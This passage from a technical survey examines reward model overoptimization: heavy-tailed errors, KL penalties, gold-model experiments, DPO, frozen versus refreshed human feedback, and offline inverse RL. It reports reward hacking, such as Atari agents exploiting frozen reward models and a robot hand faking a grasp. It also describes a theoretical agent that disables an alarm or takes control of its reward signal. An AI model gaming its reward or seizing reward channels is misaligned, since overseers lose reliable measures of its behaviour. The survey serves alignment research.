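For comparison, best-of-16 uses 1.8 nats. Going further into the tail produces the same gain with even fewer nats. A policy whose error exceeds a billion on one answer in a million also adds at least 1,000 points, but uses about 0.00003 nats. The coverage coefficient is about a million in both cases, so a chi-squared penalty would not weaken as the errors became more extreme.

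The general theorem applies to any heavy-tailed learned reward, meaning one whose chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. For any target and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy within that limit has an average learned reward above the target. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at small divergences, so the learned reward can become arbitrarily high while people get nothing more of what they value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is milder than catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense, because the true reward may only fail to improve.

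The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With the same error distribution, best-of-n would need about 320,000 drafts and 11.7 nats to raise the average error by 1,000 points. A developer could rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can create other errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

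The guarantees are much better for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence. In their counterexample, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but are larger for ordinary outcomes than for excellent ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects ordinary outcomes with large errors.

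### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has seven billion. The smaller model's scores for random token strings roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify.

Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, whereas the theorem describes a large gain in reward for little divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the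 errors are light-tailed too.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not cause overoptimization, so these measurements do not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors are not independent, because features that lead a reward model to score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse. If so, developers can't determine whether a KL penalty is enough by checking for heavy tails.

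In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agreed that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a small language model to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. This shows that tails can change during optimization, but it doesn't establish the theorem's condition, which concerns answers from the reference policy. A distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve can also still be light-tailed in the theorem's sense.

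Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 2, this divergence equals the logarithm of Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in learned reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t². In the attack experiment, the new penalty reduced the extreme scores. Scores from a second reward model, which wasn't used in training, rose and leveled off under the new penalty but rose and then fell under the KL penalty.

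### Closeness to an imitation of people

The reference policies discussed so far were worth staying close to. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a network that predicts what people would write, but the developer's trust is in the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a capable agent close to such a predictor may not keep the agent close to the people.

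An agent can have a small KL divergence from a predictor that closely matches people and still have an infinite divergence from the people themselves, which couldn't happen with an ordinary distance. Suppose people never disable a certain alarm, but the predictor has seen few such situations and gives that action a probability of 0.1%. The people's KL divergence from the predictor, the usual measure of the predictor's error, is only 0.001 nats. An agent that disables the alarm 10% of the time has a divergence of just 0.37 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the people, because they would never do it.

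Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to long plans. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. The agent pursues a flawed reward, and its highest-scoring plans may involve taking control of the reward signal. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about human behavior, and an event that has never happened but is simple to describe.
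2. Write a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts that people will act to maximize the agent's reward.
3. The second program is longer by only the few instructions needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. If these take 200 bits, its initial weight is at least 2^(−200) times that of the original.
4. Because the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit the record equally well, and more data of the same kind can't change their relative weight.
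5. When the event occurs, the agent can follow the reward-maximizing plan for a total divergence of about 200 bits, or 139 nats.

That total covers the rest of the agent's life. The predictor treats the agent's actions as evidence about people, so after a few reward-seeking actions it predicts more of them with high probability, and the penalty for continuing becomes small. An allowance of 5 nats per answer adds up to 5,000 over 1,000 answers, far more than 139 nats. A chi-squared limit has the same problem over long periods. A coverage coefficient of 10 per answer multiplies to 10^1,000 over 1,000 independent answers, while the reward-seeking plan needs at most 2^200, or about 10^60.

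More human data helps very little. A larger record rules out the simplest unprecedented events, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

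Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh doesn't have a single continuous run in which to wait. The theorem also assumes an agent able to find near-optimal plans. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but they trained an agent against a penalty based on Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model. They found that the model seldom gave simple behaviors a very low probability and that the agent exploited this. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether the highest-scoring plans are simple.

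"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes a different kind of imitator, which asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Its rule is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can yet run the ideal version. It also requires a person who can answer when something new happens, so the record would no longer be fixed.

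## Experiments in which a reward model plays the human

Testing whether true reward falls as optimization continues requires measuring it at many levels of optimization pressure. Human measurements are expensive, because detecting a small change in quality takes many judgments, and a curve needs dozens of such measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by using a gold reward model in place of people. Other researchers have since reused the design with newer models, and to test remedies such as ensembles of reward models.

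### How the design works

1. Take a large reward model that has learned from human comparisons, freeze it, and treat its score as the true reward.
2. Have the reference policy write pairs of answers, and record the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those comparisons.
4. Optimize a policy against the proxy, and score its answers with both models as it moves away from the reference policy.

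The gold model influences the policy only through the recorded comparisons. Its scores in the last step are just for measurement, so the record stays fixed.

The gold model in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10,000 for testing. Their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized against these proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n for n up to 60,000, which is a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy.

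One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n sampling selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Drafts searched | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
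| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Choosing from 30 drafts instead of 10 raised the proxy score, and the chosen draft no longer had the right answer. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, but its averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and R for the gain in gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

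best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) In the best-of-n formula, the αd term grows with the square root of KL divergence, and the βd² term, which represents the damage, grows faster.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or roughly best-of-150, a third of the peak gain would be gone at 10 nats and all of it at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million drafts.

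For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β times that distance. The gain reaches zero at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The decline is therefore more gradual, but both formulas have a peak for any positive β, and beyond it the gold score falls without limit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimization. Neither formula is good evidence about distances far beyond those tested. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for systems that can.

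Meanwhile, the proxy scores kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. An engineer who saw only the learned reward would have had no sign of the peak.

Some of the gap between the two scores is simple bad luck in selection. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score would then bring, on average,

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

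points of gold score. If the variances were equal, half the apparent gain would be real. This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind could slow the rise in gold score but never reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the reversal happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens.

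### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better with the same 90,000 training comparisons. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest drop in β can move it a long way. If β fell by a third, raising α/β from 2 to 3, the peak would move from 7.4 to 55 nats and the gain there would be about 80% higher. A better reward model therefore delays the decline, perhaps by a great deal, but under these formulas it would prevent the decline only if it reduced β to zero.

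More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Extra training on the same comparisons barely helped. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same set to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. The exact threshold may be specific to those older models. Aouad and colleagues, whose test of the √(log M) law used newer ones, found a fairly smooth rise starting from 600 comparisons.

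Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

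Adding a KL penalty had an effect like stopping early. The policy settled closer to the reference policy, but its gold score at a given divergence was not measurably higher than an unpenalized policy's. Its proxy score was higher at the same divergence, and therefore more misleading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. The result fits Huang and colleagues' argument that a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism.

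### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they give the policy no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong rankings with different formulas. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones.

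With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons, and got worse as they trained on the rest. A win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip in one run could be noise, but the same rise and fall appeared across methods and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced it with a different model, Gemma2-2B, and a different dataset.

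The one-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference policy and began to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter models held up better, and with IPO they showed little or no overoptimization. This is compatible with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in these methods a single network serves as both policy and reward model. DPO's implied reward for an answer, for example, is proportional to log(π/π_ref). A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models helped in both sets of experiments.

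Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula, with win rate in place of gold score, had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that shape for best-of-n. So the rise and fall in performance is better established than either formula.

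Overoptimization can occur here because the training objective leaves the probabilities of unrecorded answers largely unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which the record contains two comparisons between the first and second answers, and each answer won once. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. The loss is therefore the same whether a policy gives each of them half the time or gives each of them 0.1% of the time and the third answer, which nobody judged, the remaining 99.8%.

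To test whether training produces such policies, Rafailov and colleagues built a decision tree small enough to calculate the probability of every path. They first trained a network to imitate three demonstrated paths, then trained it on a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, although the amount varied between runs. They used only one comparison to exaggerate the problem, but a real record also covers a tiny share of possible answers.

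With a penalty for long summaries, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized, possibly more than it did without the penalty. Among models of the same size, accuracy on held-out comparisons had no discernible relation to win rate, so it could not be used to identify which models had overoptimized.

### What holds with newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-model design to creative writing, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models throughout. Its generative reward models, or judges, write a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one. "Answer-Only" judges write just the verdict, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.

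The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as preferred. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues then used it to label about 22,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. During optimization, policies of up to 8 billion parameters kept generating new pairs of stories, and a proxy judged them. The gold model supplied no further labels, so the record remained fixed.

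The clearest case of overoptimization was a four-billion-parameter policy with a Thinking judge of the same size. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These changes imply that the later policy would beat the earlier one 72% of the time according to the judge, but only 15% of the time according to the gold ratings.

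By step 460, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a slightly higher gold rating, 542. That judge had not been trained on the gold labels and agreed with about 60% of them, compared with about 83% for the trained judge. The ratings fluctuated too much between measurements for the small lead to be meaningful, but excessive optimization had eliminated the large advantage that the trained judge provided at its peak.

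Not every run declined like this. Several of the best runs with Answer-Only judges reached their highest gold rating between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the recorded training. On average, Answer-Only runs finished 60 points below their peak and Thinking runs 130 points below. With more training, the Answer-Only runs might have fallen further or leveled off.

Raychev and colleagues also found that the more accurate kind of judge usually produced worse policies. Thinking judges agreed with more gold labels at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons, and by an average of 126 points across all eight. In a separate test, a Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss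 would be equally robust to optimization. The newer results make that hard to defend as a general rule. However, Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the worse policies.

Larger reward models still help. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating with a 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, so a policy can benefit from a judge larger than itself. Among Thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

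The evidence on policy size is now mixed. When Raychev and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter Thinking judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the four-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the eight-billion-parameter policy around step 130. We would expect this if stronger policies exploit a judge's mistakes sooner, but the pattern did not appear with Answer-Only judges. The comparison with Gao, Schulman and Hilton is also inexact, because they located the peaks by KL divergence rather than training step, and a larger policy might change more in each step.

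Weaker regularization helped within the range Raychev and colleagues tested. The weakest of five settings gave the highest gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest over the same period. Before the gold rating peaks, keeping a policy close to its starting point only limits improvement, so the best setting depends on how far away the peak is.

These comparisons have less statistical support than one would expect from the number of runs. Each curve comes from one training run, and Raychev and colleagues used the same gold model to select the peaks and to measure them. When they resampled the recorded comparisons, five of the eight differences between Answer-Only and Thinking peaks were clearly above zero, but this test does not account for variation between training runs.

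### The limits of an artificial judge

These experiments treat the gold score as the truth, which rules out wrong judgments, one of the three causes of failure. A fall in gold score must then come from what the record omits or from what the proxy fails to learn from it. This makes the experiments a fairly clean test of whether a fixed record can replace the judge that produced it. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the proxies failed even though the gold model labeled every pair without noise.

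The design doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the record. Every proxy discussed here was smaller than its gold model, and larger proxies did better with the same data, so limited capacity or weaker pretraining explains part of the failure. This gives some support to the inductive-bias view, since better learners learned more from the same record. An experiment with a proxy as large as the gold model would help separate the effect of the record from the effect of the proxy's limitations.

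The gold model is also a network trained on a limited set of human judgments, so its scores may be wrong for the unusual answers that optimization produces. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge". A proxy trained on its labels may learn the same mistakes. If both overrate confident prose, for instance, a policy's answers can become more confident while its gold score keeps rising, and the experiment will understate the harm to readers. The experiment could also overstate the harm, if the gold model gives low scores to good answers unlike anything in its training data.

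Raychev and colleagues had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the best stories from Answer-Only and Thinking runs in two of their settings. Based on the gold ratings, the Answer-Only stories should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons. They won 42, which is compatible with no difference. The second judge followed different instructions and was also a Qwen3 model, so there is no reason to trust it more than the gold model. But if changing the judge can remove most of an advantage, the ranking of the two methods may reflect the choice of gold model more than the quality of the writing.

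In one setting of the same experiments, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line. The gold model could not detect this flaw because it compared only two stories at a time, but a person who read several of them would notice it quickly.

Rafailov and colleagues' experiments avoid part of this problem because people supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 only judged the results. The rise and fall in their curves therefore can't come from training a proxy on another network's labels, but it could partly reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and the human labelers'. Stiennon and colleagues found earlier that labelers disliked heavily optimized summaries, which is better evidence that the fall also occurs when people judge the results, though it covers a single task.

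No gold model can reveal mistakes in human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their work, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look like it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the judgments of the people who gave that feedback would probably give the trick a high score, and so would a proxy trained on the gold model's labels. Both scores would rise together, so the trick would look like a success in the experiment.

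## Experiments that freeze human feedback or keep refreshing it

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score could have fallen because the record had gaps or because the smaller reward models were limited. Researchers can partly separate these causes by training the same kind of learner twice, once on a frozen record and once with new judgments of its latest behavior. If the new judgments remove the failure, missing data caused it. If they don't, the cause is probably the judgments themselves or the model that learns from them, although new data can also arrive too slowly to fill every gap.

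### Collecting every comparison at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this test on Atari games and simulated robots. Their agent never saw the game score. It trained on the current output of a reward model, which learned from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Normally the comparisons arrived throughout training. In the Atari games, 500 of them used clips from the untrained agent and about 5,000 used clips from its later play. For the frozen version, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start.

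In both versions, a program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so none of the judgments were wrong. Both versions also used about the same number of labels, but the frozen version still did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to win them, and kept up extremely long volleys by repeating the same moves.

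Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably showed few points won, and more clips of the same beginner would mostly have added lost points.

### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

A record that included skilled play might be enough, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games, using an expert's demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons, 6,300 of which arrived during 50 million steps of play. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

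Agents trained on frozen reward models had a fully trained model from their first step, but they did not do significantly better than agents trained with live feedback in any game, and they did much worse in three. With live feedback, agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. With the frozen models, the predicted reward in these games rose sharply during training while the actual score plummeted.

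Each frozen reward model had already trained one agent successfully. While that agent was training, any trick it relied on soon appeared in the clips, and the labels corrected the reward for it. The second agent found tricks that no one had labeled. Some exploited timing, because the reward models matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. For example, if a model rewards approaching a door instead of going through it, an agent can keep approaching the door.

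Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. With live feedback, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the score then recovered. Since the labels in this comparison also came from the game score, gaps in the record best explain the three failures.

Live feedback from people was clearly less effective than the program's feedback in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were also mistakes, which did particular harm in that game. More human labels improved the results in Pong, but the gap remained. The labels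 covered the agent's latest behavior, and the problem was what they rewarded.

### New answers without new judgments

Researchers call a language model training method online if the policy generates new answers during training, and offline if it learns from stored data. Online training doesn't necessarily involve new human judgments. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same fixed record.

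An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the answers in four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies learned directly from these comparisons. The online policies wrote new pairs of answers, and a proxy trained on the same comparisons chose the winners. Both kinds of policy used IPO, the relative of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues also tested. On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The online policies generally did better at a given divergence, and their peak performance was higher.

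Tang and colleagues then asked whether the online policies did better because their training data covered more kinds of answers. They saved every pair an online run had generated, along with the proxy's labels, then shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on them in random order gave results little better than ordinary offline training, even though the data were the same as in the online run. Shuffling hurt performance only when there was a lot of it.

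So coverage alone doesn't explain the gap, at least with IPO. But on the chat dataset, the shuffled pairs brought the offline policy much closer to the online one. They nearly closed the gap when the researchers replaced IPO with simply imitating the winning answer in each pair. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs also shrank for larger policies in two of the three tasks tested.

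In another test, the finished online policy wrote both answers in each pair and the gold model labeled them. These answers were much better than the offline policies could write, and the labels were correct, but training on them barely improved the starting policy. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better. Good examples seem to help most when they are close to what the learner already does, which is hard to arrange in advance for a learner that keeps changing.

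Gaps in the record can still cause harm. The proxy's labels on the saved pairs all came from the original comparisons, so the extra coverage added no new information about the gold model's preferences. The proxy also became less accurate as the online policies moved away from the recorded answers, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why those policies eventually got worse.

Fresh answers can even be a disadvantage if the judge stays the same. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared online and offline DPO using the same external reward model. Offline DPO improved the evaluation score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper suggests that online training repeatedly exposes the policy to the reward model's biases, so the policy learns to exploit them. This is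 plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect from other differences between the two methods.

### Repeated rounds of new judgments

Policies can move a long way from the answers that people judged. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites training at Anthropic in which the average ratio between an answer's new and original probability passed e^25, or about 72 billion. Ye and colleagues also measured a KL divergence of 456 between Google's seven-billion-parameter and two-billion-parameter Gemma models. A developer who trains the smaller model on comparisons of the larger one's answers therefore starts with very poor coverage. They conclude that the coverage terms in offline guarantees probably become extremely large in practice.

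Collecting judgments in rounds lets them cover the answers that the policy gives as it changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner limited to comparisons of the original policy's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many. A learner that collects each batch from its latest policy can reach the same error with exponentially fewer comparisons, provided that the batches are large enough.

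Xiong and colleagues adapted DPO to train the model again after each batch of new comparisons, always measuring KL divergence from the original model. They used a variant of the main policy to produce more varied answers to compare. Their seven-billion-parameter model won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the method outperformed ordinary DPO. This is evidence that new comparisons are useful, but we can't tell from a finished model's win rate whether further optimization would still make it worse.

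Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the effect of refreshing feedback directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against that proxy. They repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

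In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round's optimization restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

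The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, but this changes both the amount of data and its source, so it doesn't show which one helped. Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the first record. Both versions avoided the collapse. Since the number of comparisons and the kind of proxy stayed the same, the improvement must have come from which answers the gold model had judged. This is the clearest evidence from language models that missing data caused the collapse.

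A gold model supplied the judgments, so errors in them can't explain the remaining overoptimization. Its cause is otherwise unclear. Larger proxies did better, and the smaller ones had one-hundredth as many parameters as the gold model, which suggests limited capacity was partly responsible. New gaps in the comparisons may also have contributed, since in every round the proxy's scores began to diverge from the gold scores again once the policy had moved beyond the latest comparisons.

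Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. If that policy had already overoptimized, new judgments often failed to repair it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Even accurate comparisons between nearly identical answers contain little information. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a related limit of online preference training, which can use only what the learner produces. Restarting each round from the original policy avoids the problem but discards what the later policy learned.

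### What refreshing costs

Refreshing human feedback costs little in simple games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels, at a few seconds each, took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. A specialist who needed ten minutes to compare two pieces of legal or medical advice would take more than 800 hours to make 5,000 comparisons, and the developer would have to pay for new comparisons in every round.

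Keeping the old comparisons also makes each round require more computation than the last. Over four rounds of equal size, Wolf and colleagues' best method processes ten times as much reward-model training data as it would in one round, because the proxies train on one, two, three and then four batches. People must also be available during training. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a language model to reply to customer reviews, uses only logged data because collecting live feedback from users is expensive.

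### Judgments that are wrong or come too late

New feedback can correct a failure only if raters can recognize it. If raters prefer a convincing proof with a hidden error to an honest admission of failure, each new round adds wrong labels in the area the optimizer is searching. Ye and colleagues point out that raters consulted during training can make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. Training may also make a model's mistakes harder for raters to notice.

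Another weakness of refreshing feedback is that the agent usually has to do something before anyone can object to it. Ibarz and colleagues say that annotators can correct an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the agent's behavior. When people supplied the labels, they labeled about every six hours, and the agent played about 1.2 million steps in between. Their 6,800 comparisons covered less than 1% of its play, so an action that occurred only once would probably never have reached an annotator. Correcting the agent afterward is acceptable in an Atari game, which a program can restart, but it would not recover a hospital's records if an agent had deleted the only copy.

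When an action can't be undone, people would have to judge a plan or the result of a simulation before the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues' proposal that agents keep learning what people prefer would require agents to ask for such judgments. But people can respond only to harms that the plan or simulation shows, and the agent has to know which actions to ask about.

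## Offline control experiments with learned and deliberately wrong rewards

Some agents can't try out actions before deployment. A hospital won't let a learning program experiment with drug doses, but it may have years of records of what its doctors did. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely from logs like these. In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the log contains situations, actions and what happened next, but no rewards. The learner has to infer both what the demonstrators wanted and how the environment responds to actions.

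The learned model of the environment's dynamics is a simulator in which a policy can practice. A policy may then score well because the simulator wrongly predicts that an action leads to a good state, or because the reward overrates the state the action leads to. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a simulated agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person asked which run was better at the task might choose the shortcut, and a reward learned from that answer would reinforce the simulator's mistake.

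### A conservative method, step by step

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, tried to control both kinds of error. Their method uses expert demonstrations and, where available, lower-quality behavior that shows more of the environment. It works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on all the logged steps to predict the next state. Each network predicts a bell curve, and the widest curve measures how uncertain the step is.
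2. Choose an uncertainty threshold. Ignore expert steps above it, and share their weight equally among all the recorded steps below it.
3. Train a policy in the simulator on the current reward, with a bonus for randomness and a penalty for departing from recorded behavior.
4. Adjust the reward so that it rises on the trusted recorded steps and falls on the steps that the policy took in simulation.
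5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Apart from a term that keeps the scores small, the reward update minimizes

average reward of simulated steps − weighted average reward of trusted recorded steps

If 1,000 of 10,000 expert steps are too uncertain, 10% of the weight in the second average moves to the trusted steps. The reward for a step that is common in simulation but absent from the trusted data can only fall, so a trick that depends on such steps soon stops earning reward.

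Yue and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the expert. For true rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount rate γ, the average loss per step is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × dynamics error + 2 × (mismatch with the recorded expert + sampling error in the record)

Each of the three errors is a difference between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 the first multiplier is 198, so an average dynamics error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. The learned reward doesn't appear in the bound. A policy that takes the same actions as the expert, equally often and in the same states, earns the same amount under any reward function. The guarantee is therefore about imitation, and it would hold even if the learned reward were badly wrong about everything the expert never did.

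The 2023 experiments used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of logged behavior. With 10,000 expert steps, the method scored 4,991 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where the expert data averaged 5,010. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored 4,975 against the expert's 10,749. It outscored every rival method in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and data. A simpler method that put an existing conservative algorithm inside ordinary inverse reinforcement learning scored below 50 on all four robots with the same expert data. Stricter uncertainty thresholds generally helped, which supports the idea that pessimism explains the method's advantage. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) proposes a maximum-likelihood approach to the same problem.

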